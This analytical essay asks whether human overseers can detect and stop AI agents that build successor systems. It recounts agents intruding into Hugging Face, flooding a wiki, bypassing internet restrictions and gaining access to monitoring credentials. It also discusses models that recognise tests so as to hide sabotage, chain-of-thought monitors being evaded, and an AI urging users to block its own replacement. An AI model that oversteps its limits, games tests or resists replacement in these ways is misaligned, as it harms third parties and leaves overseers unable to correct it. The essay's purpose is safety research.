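| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and made repairs, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
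| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began to investigate |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence that linked the agents to Hugging Face | They told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 23–29 July | Staff found a further copy from the same model family still running | They reported the family shut down on 23 July and shut down the further copy on the 29th |

The first containment came nine days after the intrusion began, and it took nine more days to shut down the last copy that OpenAI found. Overseers that slow could still stop a three-month training run, but not a build that took a week. If we count from the signs in late May, OpenAI needed about eight weeks. The delay came more from failing to understand alerts than from a lack of them, since staff had three chances to see the larger problem before the intrusion began. Cao suggests measuring human oversight by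 how long engineers take to notice a problem and how long they take to recognise its seriousness, and OpenAI did badly on the second.

Hugging Face, which had no control over the agents, reacted sooner than OpenAI, which owned them. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and somebody had alerted the FBI. So outsiders can sometimes notice what an AI's overseers miss, but only if the AI does something to them. They would have no reason to notice a training run that stayed inside the company.

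SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports a separate episode in which agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Moderators began deleting pages in June, but the agents tried to continue. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to OpenAI. The researchers who uncovered the episode inferred from this that the company had found out and stepped in. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it hadn't disclosed the matter publicly.

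OpenAI reacted much faster on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot although it was meant to have no live internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says this caused confusion about whether the run should stop. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

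A few hours is a large improvement on nine days, and is short enough to interrupt almost any build. But this problem was easier than catching an unauthorised build, because one agent in one known run had broken a clear rule and the monitor was checking for exactly that. An unauthorised build might not break any rule that is so simple to check.

OpenAI later had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found ways out, which the company fixed, but according to its statement in The Tribune, it found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This is useful evidence that monitoring can work even when confinement fails. However, "trivially" doesn't rule out harder routes, and OpenAI was testing its own defences.

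### Why people are slow

People can't read as fast as agents work. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. At the same pace, the agents could have taken about 400 more actions in the two and a half hours OpenAI needed to stop its September run. Cybernews reports Cao's concern that engineers who can't check the agents' work in time become "rubber stamps".

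Automatic alerts help, but somebody has to decide which ones are serious. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Reviewing those 1,000 false alarms at 20 minutes each would take more than 40 full-time staff. If the company makes the monitor less sensitive, it will miss more real problems, and if staff dismiss alerts quickly, they may dismiss a serious one. The advice of 27 June to let the test continue looks bad now, but OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests, which normally produce odd network activity.

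Stopping is also expensive. If a training run costs $300 million over 90 days, each lost day costs more than $3 million, and a rival may use that day to catch up. The person deciding whether to stop will usually have to weigh an ambiguous alert against a certain loss. Companies do sometimes accept that loss. OpenAI slowed its scaling after July so that its safeguards could catch up, but this followed a public incident, when waiting had also become harmful to the company. Managers face much less pressure to act on an early warning that nobody outside has heard about.

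OpenAI proposes safeguards that work at the speed of the agents, which means using AI to monitor AI. Judging by the July records, this could work well, since some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorised. OpenAI ran its automatic review system on a sample of those records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company used that system in its products but hadn't applied it to these tests. Switching it on would have been much cheaper than training new human reviewers, and it might have cut the time to notice from weeks to minutes.

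It also makes people dependent on AI for the evidence. When Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, it tried frontier AI models, but The Record reports that their safety filters blocked the analysis. The company then used an open-weight Chinese model. Staff could see the refusal and work around it. But if the AI under suspicion, or a closely related model, summarised the logs and left out the important line, its overseers might not know that anything was missing.

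An AI that controlled the monitoring system could change the evidence at its source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's alerts still worked on 19 July, so having those credentials evidently didn't let the agents stay hidden. Independent investigators can check a company's conclusions, but they need access to the right period. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to look only at 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings of May and June and the days when OpenAI finally noticed.

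## Can a weaker overseer tell whether the successor is safe?

Overseers who could stop a build in time would still have to know whether they should. If the AI building the successor is better at AI research than they are, they will have to judge a system they couldn't have made themselves.

### Checking and making

A weaker overseer has some hope of judging a stronger successor, because checking work is often much easier than doing it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 1,022,117 takes a while with pencil and paper, but anyone given 1,009 and 1,013 can multiply them in a minute. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a simple program can then check line by line. Software can also be easier to check than to write. Anthropic can use a clock and some correctness checks to tell whether a model has made training code 52 times faster, even if none of its engineers could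 have written the code.

One example of a system deceiving its owners is enough to show that it is unsafe, and a weak overseer may well understand the example once somebody finds it. But no single example can show that a system is safe, because safety depends on everything it would do, including in situations nobody has tried. The situations that matter most are also the hardest to test. Suppose overseers want to know whether a successor would copy its weights to outside computers if it were sure of getting away with it. Giving it a real opportunity may cause the disaster they want to rule out, but the successor may notice if the opportunity is fake.

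A proof or a program also comes with an exact statement of what it should achieve. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people. It distinguishes whether a system meets its specification from whether the specification is what people need. Nobody has an exact specification of "safe" for a system that can do almost anything. Song and colleagues also warn that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple details of the experiment.

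Other dangerous industries put numbers on their risks. American regulators, for example, want the annual risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that computer scientists can't yet give robust figures of that kind for AI, partly because they often can't trace how a model gets from an input to an output.

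Overseers have an easier job if they judge only what the system does, for example by reading each change it makes to the training code. They then don't have to predict its behaviour in every situation, but they still have to understand each change before its effects become irreversible. Conitzer doubts that people could always do this. He compares it to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback about whether to have dinner before going to the park, but even after the move it won't really understand what happened.

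### Is it mathematically impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that perfect checking is impossible in principle. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this in every case. The paper shows that a perfect detector of harm would provide such a procedure, so no such detector can exist.

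1. Suppose somebody has a procedure, called Harm, that takes any program and input, always finishes, and always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program $T$ and any input $I$.
3. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
4. Running $T$ in isolation harms nobody, so the new program does harm if $T$ stops, and only then.
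5. Give the new program to Harm. The answer reveals whether $T$ stops.
6. This would work for every $T$ and $I$, which contradicts Turing's result. So Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligent machine, they assume it could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Roman Yampolskiy makes this point in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), though he is very sceptical that people can control advanced AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, compares the result to the fact that no method can settle every mathematical statement, which doesn't stop anyone from proving Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers routinely work out what particular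 programs will do, and they could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since illustrated this. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that does as much as possible before it stops, and no general procedure can identify all of them. When their paper came out, about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. People believed these machines would run forever but hadn't proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) then settled whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops, without a general procedure and in a proof that a computer checked. But a five-state machine is far simpler than a neural network with billions of weights, and this was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years.

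Overseers can also avoid the theorem by being cautious. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the controls stop it when it would do harm and let it run otherwise. Overseers who give up the second requirement can reject every successor they don't understand, or run none at all. They would lose some harmless and useful systems, but no theorem rules this out. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate checking might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero, and nuclear regulators already accept reactors with some risk of failure.

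The theorem's limit would also apply to a stronger overseer, and it applies even to someone who wants a perfect checker for spreadsheets. So the theorem doesn't particularly support step 4 of the argument, which is about weaker parties.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes to avoid the problem by building AI only from operations that people have proved to be aligned, and by requiring it to stop after a finite number of steps. Today's models are not built this way, so developers would have to start again with a different kind of AI.

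Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that overseers could in principle check one fixed system at one moment, though it might take impossibly long. But he argues that no general procedure can tell whether a system will stay safe after it next changes itself, which is closer to the problem of successors. He argues that having another AI supervise the system doesn't help, because a supervisor general enough for the job would be just as hard to certify. However, overseers can freeze each version and check it again before it runs, instead of relying on one certificate for every future version, as long as they still control whether it runs.

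For present models, the number of possible prompts is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it writes, so it will always get to the next one. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10{,}000^{1000} = 10^{4000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 words. Nobody can try them all, so overseers have to judge the model from a sample.

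### The evidence overseers have now

A sample of tests is useful only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues say that tests before release often fail to predict real behaviour, and that models now exploit loopholes in them more often. Sabotage is also harder to catch if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model would sabotage one real task in 100, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. It would then commit sabotage in only one test in 2,000. Overseers would need about 6,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, compared with about 300 if it couldn't recognise tests.

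Models can recognise a test without planning to deceive anyone, and many that recognise one would behave just as well in real use. But a good test result no longer clearly distinguishes them from models that behave well only when tested.

Overseers can also read a model's reasoning, because many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's records from July suggest that a monitor can catch a lot this way. In a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo.

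Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less reliable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a model it began releasing in September 2026, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought, compared with earlier models. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. They found no sign that it hid its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and they think the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. If so, evasion would be less of a concern for building a successor, which probably takes a lot of reasoning.

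OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. So the newer model seems better behaved but is harder to check. Overseers can't simply treat the better behaviour as making up for the difficulty of checking, because their confidence in a model's good behaviour depends partly on being able to check it.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network several times, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies adopt and extend the technique, future models might reason in ways people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

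### Strong students with weak teachers

Researchers want to make up for these weaknesses with scalable oversight, which means methods for a weaker judge to check a stronger system's work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Collin Burns and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which a weaker model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers test whether the stronger model does better than the weaker one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls it surprising that the stronger model can sometimes outperform the labels it learned from. A likely reason is that the stronger model already knows much of what it needs, and the labels mainly show it which task to do.

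Anthropic's agents worked on a version of this problem and closed 97% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to larger models, so it doesn't show that the method could supervise a frontier successor.

Researchers can measure that gap only when somebody knows the correct answers, and scale won't change that. If a successor surpasses all its supervisors, nobody may know them. Yang and colleagues make the related point that human feedback may stop being informative enough for training once a model is as good as the people giving it. A student that understands its teacher's mistakes could also learn to repeat them, since training on the teacher's labels rewards this.

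### Overseers with ratings

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. From the results they gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

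$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, it is one in eleven, or about 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In their theory, general ability has no effect on play until it reaches some minimum, then improves play steadily, and stops helping once a player has mastered the game, as happens in noughts and crosses. They fitted lines to the ratings and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points above the overseer's.

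| Game | What the overseer must do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to find a hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | System under oversight | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

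These numbers are poor, and the best one, for debate, is worse than it looks because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The numbers also assume the best possible number of intermediate overseers, and they fall further as the gap grows.

There are good reasons not to take these results too literally. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the researchers couldn't test a gap as large as 400 points. All of the models date from early 2025 or before. In the code game, stronger models produced more working backdoors but didn't hide them any better. In Wargames, the models role-played an escape, which is very different from escaping, and another language model decided what happened.

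The games also make every Houdini an opponent, while a real successor might not want to deceive anyone. If one successor in ten were hostile and the overseer caught only 10% of the hostile ones, nine hostile successors in every 100 built would go undetected. That is much better than the 90 that would go undetected if all were hostile, but still far too many for a company that plans to build a long series of successors.

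### Small steps

The most hopeful answer is that people could check a model slightly stronger than the ones they already trust, then use it to help check the next, and so on. Each overseer would then face only a narrow gap in capability, so nobody would have to oversee a vastly stronger system directly. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and work out when it helps.

Every check in the chain has to succeed, so the chance that they all do is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks. Suppose the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game on both sides. The result then depends on how much higher the overseer's rating is than its opponent's when both have the same general ability. Engels and colleagues' formula gives these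 chances that the whole chain succeeds.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

If the task gives the overseer no advantage, small steps make oversight less likely to succeed, because even an opponent of equal ability wins half the time. If the advantage is large, small steps help a little at this distance and more when the final system is further ahead. So the task itself has to favour the overseer, even when the gap is kept narrow.

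Even if oversight is likely to succeed for each successor, the chance that it succeeds every time falls as more successors are built. The next table shows this decline, assuming that the chance of success is the same in every generation and that one failure means a permanent loss of control.

| Success in each generation | Success in all of ten generations | Time until the chance of having kept control falls to half, at six months a generation | The same, at two weeks a generation |
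|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3.3 years | 3 months |
| 99% | 90% | 34 years | 2.7 years |
| 99.9% | 99% | 346 years | 27 years |

If successors arrive faster, overseers need better checks as well as quicker ones. The assumption that one failure is permanent may be too pessimistic, since a later check could catch what an earlier one missed. But treating the checks as independent may be too optimistic. If an overseer misses a hostile model and then trusts it to judge the next one, every later check may be worthless.

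Human overseers have some advantages over a model of similar ability. They can keep its records, rerun the same task thousands of times, examine its weights, and compare its answers with those of other models. The model may have to avoid suspicion every time, because they need to catch it only once. But these advantages have to last as models improve, and the decline in Astra's readable reasoning suggests that one of them may not.

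The steps also have to be small in the abilities that matter. A new training run may raise a model's general score slightly and its skill at deception a lot, and the overseers might not find out until they test it. Developers could test a model several times during training, but each pause delays the work and costs money, and in a race they may prefer fewer, larger steps.

The trusted models also have to report honestly on the next one. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors, and an overseer could do the same with the system it is checking. People can test whether an overseer reports models that have been deliberately sabotaged. This would catch a careless overseer, but a dishonest one might recognise the test and report only the sabotaged models. The chain also has to start with a model that deserves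 trust, and people have to check that one without an equally strong trusted model to help them.

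## Could a safe but weaker AI keep others from building a stronger one?

Even if a company could reliably check every successor it built, a less careful rival might build one that nobody can control. The careful company could try to use its safe AI to stop the rival, but Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no AI could do this and still be safe unless its makers had already solved alignment.

### Yudkowsky's argument

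His argument has four premises.

1. If one project holds back, the others are free to continue. Powerful chips are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build what at first only the leader could. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the first project could destroy the world, five others could too.
2. Somebody must therefore do something that stops all of them. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act.
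3. An AI that is too weak to be dangerous is also too weak for a pivotal act.
4. An AI that is strong enough for one could also kill everybody, so its makers have to align it before they use it.

A weak pivotal act would be an exception to the third premise. It is something an AI too weak to be dangerous could do that would keep anyone from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky thinks there are none. He says anyone can make a safe object, such as a sponge, but a sponge doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

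The fourth premise depends on his view that abilities generalise. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones. In the same way, an AI that can break into every rival's data centre can probably break into its owner's. Its makers might give it goals that keep it from doing so, but they would then be relying on alignment rather than weakness.

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is to have an AI design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every graphics chip in the world. He doesn't want anyone to do this, because the machines would face so many complications outdoors that aligning the AI behind them would be needlessly hard. He says he has an easier act in mind but doesn't describe it. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act takes, and he thinks it is only a mild overestimate. He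 also uses it to test proposed methods for making AI safe, by asking whether they would still work on an AI that could shut down all those chips.

The example also shows that he sets a demanding standard for success. Melting the chips and preventing new ones would suspend AI development until somebody deliberately allowed it again. He contrasts this with a brief and costly delay, which wouldn't be enough. But if a dangerous system were two years away and somebody pushed it back to ten, alignment researchers would have five times as long, and most of them would be very glad of the extra time. Most of what a weaker AI could plausibly do would delay development in this way rather than suspend it.

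### The dilemma

Yudkowsky had made the same case a year earlier, in a written conversation in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. He expected a period of three months to two years, at best, when only a few actors would have dangerously scalable AI. They would have to use it to prevent the disaster that would follow once too many others had it. He said that if this didn't require superintelligence, "we could go do that thing right now", but he knew of no such action that people could take.

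That remark leads to a dilemma for anyone who proposes a weak pivotal act. If a safe AI could do it, people could do it already. If people couldn't, then an AI that could is not safe. Let $h$ be the level of ability that people already have, $p$ the lowest level that is enough for the act, and $d$ the lowest level at which a misaligned AI would be dangerous. A weak pivotal act that people have to wait for AI to carry out exists only if

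$$h < p < d.$$

Yudkowsky claims that nothing fits between $h$ and $d$. Gradual progress doesn't refute this, although people sometimes assume it does, because AI could improve very smoothly and still pass $d$ before it reached $p$.

The gap between them may be even smaller than he assumes. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that an AI far short of superintelligence could still cause a catastrophe, for instance by bribing people into starting a nuclear war. The agents that broke into Hugging Face give this some support, since they did real damage outside their owner's company without being superhuman at everything. If AI becomes dangerous that early, being weak does little to make it safe.

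### Could people really do it already?

An AI can be useful because it is fast, easy to trust or able to run as many copies, even if a person could do everything it can do. The dilemma leaves this out by reducing ability to a single number.

Suppose that finding and repairing the serious flaws in the world's most important software would take 200,000 years of skilled work. In principle, 100,000 qualified people could finish in two years if they dropped everything else, but in practice they won't, because they have other jobs and nobody is paying them to do this one. A million copies of an AI, each working at the speed of one person, would finish in about ten weeks.

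A weaker AI could also help if rivals trusted it to inspect each other. Two companies might promise not to train any model above a certain size, but neither would want the other's inspectors to read its records, because a person who has seen a trade secret can't forget it. An AI with the skill of a good auditor could read all the records, report only whether there was a forbidden training run, and then be deleted.

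These advantages are real, but they also change $d$. An AI that can find flaws to repair them can also exploit them, and a million misaligned copies doing that would be very dangerous. The inspector is a better case because it needs to read a lot but take few actions. However, each company would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with it, and nobody can yet establish this by examining its weights.

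A narrow AI might also be far better than people at one harmless thing. Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, and Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that if aliens would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, a shallow system that had learned a huge number of patterns in proofs might plausibly save the world. He thought that helping people solve alignment was almost nothing like this.

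Yudkowsky makes a large concession in accepting that an AI can be superhuman at something useful and still be fairly safe. But he denies that any task of this kind would stop the other projects. His third premise is therefore a claim about which tasks exist, and he supports it mainly by observing that nobody has named a suitable one. This is reasonable evidence, since people have looked for one, but it is far from a proof.

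### Many contributions instead of one act

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, replied in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, because aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. They can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up "free energy", his term for the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. If aligned systems already do the profitable online work and use the spare computers, less is left for an unaligned AI.

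Suppose that a dangerous system is three years away and alignment research needs ten. No single contribution that adds two years would be pivotal, but four would add eight, which is enough. This works only if the delays add up and affect every project, including the least cooperative one. Delaying nine projects out of ten does nothing if the tenth was in the lead. Yudkowsky would say that this is what will go wrong.

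Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what AI will be like just before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that suddenly overpowers everyone with new technology. Christiano expects that, by the time any AI could do this, slightly weaker systems will already have either transformed research or killed people in less dramatic ways. He expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, much as human researchers do. He also says an AI that could double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research. He thinks $p$ in the inequality is lower than Yudkowsky does, because helping with research takes less ability than defeating every rival, and he expects useful systems to arrive well before catastrophic ones.

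The record of 2026 supports Christiano's view that AI would become useful for AI research gradually, and Anthropic's agents have already done alignment experiments. But his argument also depends on AI's help with alignment keeping up with its help with everything else, and companies have more commercial reason to pay for the latter. Christiano himself writes that valuable AI products will probably be possible without solving alignment, so nothing will force companies to solve it until it's too late.

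His objection to the forceful kind of pivotal act is the most persuasive part of his reply. A company powerful enough to take away everyone's chips could also dictate a new world order. States would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and he thinks they would respond much more strongly than Yudkowsky expects. He finds ordinary political influence more promising, although he grants that a successful policy against building powerful AI would be historically unusual. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence.

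### What happens if a company plans such an act

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI that is safe only because it is weak could not keep everyone else from building a dangerous one. But in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and an earlier essay, he argues that merely planning a pivotal act makes the situation more dangerous.

If a company plans to use its AI to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals will eventually hear about it, perhaps from former employees. They will fear that the company might kill them by mistake, or simply that it will attack their property, so they will hurry to build such an AI first. The company also has to hire people willing to break into other firms for the greater good. Its chief executive has to worry that one of them, with a different idea of the greater good, will steal a copy of the AI and use it against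 the company. If the plan comes close to working, the team will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop it.

Critch also argues that Yudkowsky's first two premises don't show that the leading company must act by force. Even if a dangerous AI will appear if the world allows other projects to continue, the company doesn't have to stop them itself. Well before it has an AI that could stop them, it will have surprising systems that it can show to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

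Critch therefore separates the outcome of a pivotal act from the act itself. His example is an "AI immune system" in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable hardware that seems to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. But several states and companies could each design, build or install a part of it, with each government deciding what happens on its own territory. Although he doesn't predict that this will succeed, Critch thinks it would be safer and easier because it doesn't change the whole world at once and nobody has to fear a single conqueror.

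Yudkowsky replied to him in the comments, asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that proposals sound less frightening when they are vague, and that he had chosen his own example to be frank about how frightening such things are. Another commenter doubted that anyone could make the monitoring secure, because a system that recognises rogue AI has to be complicated and constantly updated, so a sufficiently clever AI could probably hack it to keep it from raising an alarm.

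Yudkowsky's questions are fair, and Critch's example doesn't answer them. They show that spreading the work over many institutions won't remove the need for coercion if an important country refuses to take part. But they don't refute Critch's argument about fear and racing, which is a good reason for a company not to plan a pivotal act even if it thinks one is necessary.

### A guardian that buys time

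The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed something more ambitious a decade earlier. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, suggested that people build one AI whose job is to keep anyone from creating more powerful technology until they know how to do it well. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a large number of robots. Its built-in goals would include

- hardly ever changing its own goals, and not rapidly changing its own intelligence;
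- preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand;
- taking seriously any thoughtful suggestion that it was misinterpreting its goals;
- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

He acknowledges that the 200 years are arbitrary. He considered a permanent ban on new technology undesirable, but the abstract of his 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also mentions a guardian that would hold back superintelligence forever.

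Goertzel calls the guardian only mildly superhuman, but he imagines it as far above people as people are above apes. By Yudkowsky's standard, such a system is dangerous. It fits the fourth premise, where the AI is strong enough for the act and its makers must already have aligned it. *Nanny AI* describes a similar objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that building a safe guardian would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence.

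They are mostly right, though a guardian that hardly changes avoids the problem of keeping its goals through repeated self-improvement. The problem returns when the guardian has to hand over to its successor, but by then people would have had up to two centuries to work on it.

Goertzel's answers to other objections depend heavily on how the AI works. He thought the first advanced systems would have explicit goals that programmers could write down, and admitted that turning an AI into a guardian might be harder if its designers didn't understand it well. The designers of today's models don't understand them well. He also dismissed Omohundro's argument that AI systems tend to seek power and resources, because he thought it concerned AIs competing with equals. But the chess robot in Omohundro's example had a reason to improve itself even though it had no rival. In case the guardian misunderstood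 its goals, Goertzel relied on its instruction to consider that it might be wrong, but he conceded that it could misunderstand that instruction too.

Someone would also have to put the guardian in charge. Goertzel says this would take either one party acting without permission or much closer cooperation between the most powerful governments than exists today. The first option raises all of Critch's worries again. If governments cooperated that closely, they might be able to agree on restraint without a guardian.

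### When everyone's AI follows orders

The difficulty so far has been stopping others before they build a dangerous AI. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, asked in 2024 what would happen if everybody could align their AI and that problem largely went away. He expects the first very capable systems to be aligned to their owners' instructions, because this seems easier than giving an AI good values of its own and because owners will prefer it.

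Herd doubts that the first owner of such an AI would stop others from building their own. If progress is fairly slow, the AI would have to sabotage rival projects through their software, because it couldn't just melt everyone's chips, and then monitor the world to prevent new projects. This might fail or provoke a nuclear war, and many owners would lack the nerve to try it. In his scenario, the number of owners grows, each with an AI that can improve itself, until one orders theirs to hide, become stronger and take over. The AI could do this in automated factories, underground or, if necessary, far from Earth. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by a growing number of players, in which the first to attack probably wins.

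The more owners there are, the more likely one of them is to give such an order. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of doing so, the chance of getting through 20 years without such an order is about 55% with three owners and about 0.2% with 30.

A reader objected that if the first attacker can win, the first owner could have carried out a pivotal act, and if a pivotal act is too hard, a later attacker should fail too. Herd replied that an act can be very difficult and still succeed. He could also have said that a responsible owner wants to stop the others without killing millions of people, while an attacker may not care. But the objection does weaken his view that an attacker would win almost automatically, especially if the defenders' AIs are just as good and had a head start.

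Herd asked readers to prove him wrong. He thought none of their suggestions solved the problem, but he accepted some partial answers. A handful of AIs under a few governments might coexist for a while, as the nine nuclear powers have so far, though not indefinitely unless the AIs discover better ways to cooperate than people have. A small group of owners with similar values could act together to prevent further spread, and might monitor everyone else, ideally with encryption that protects privacy. He mainly hopes that the first people who talk to a superhuman AI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other governments, and use the AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible.

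More recent academic papers also raise the concern that alignment alone isn't enough. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that aligned AI carries catastrophic risks of its own, because whoever had a near-monopoly on it could hold far more power than any present technology gives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that, under competition, those who don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those who do. A safe AI with scruples could therefore fall behind even if it worked perfectly. But a single owner strong enough to prevent Herd's disaster would have the monopoly that *Misalignment or misuse?* warns about.

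### What a weaker AI could contribute

A weaker AI could help in at least four ways that don't require it to overpower anyone.

A safe but weaker AI could produce better evidence of danger. AI agents can run far more experiments than human testers and may find examples of sabotage or deception that persuade sceptics. But this evidence won't prevent anything unless somebody acts on it. The Hugging Face incident accidentally gave OpenAI a very clear example, and OpenAI slowed down, but the incident did not oblige its rivals to do the same. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* imagines a stranger kind of evidence, a warning from an AI that fears being replaced and urges its users to contact their politicians and block the next model. People might take the warning seriously, or they might reasonably distrust it because the AI has a stake in the outcome.

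A safe but weaker AI could also help verify agreements by searching satellite images, chip sales and computer logs for signs of a forbidden training run. Of the four, this comes closest to prevention, since a state that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat. But there must first be an agreement to verify, and the AI can only report a violation, so somebody with power has to respond. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American company solves alignment in the 2030s and asks its superhuman AI to set up global monitoring. Even then, the system takes time to develop and needs a lot of trust and political support, so a lack of intelligence is evidently not the only obstacle to verification.

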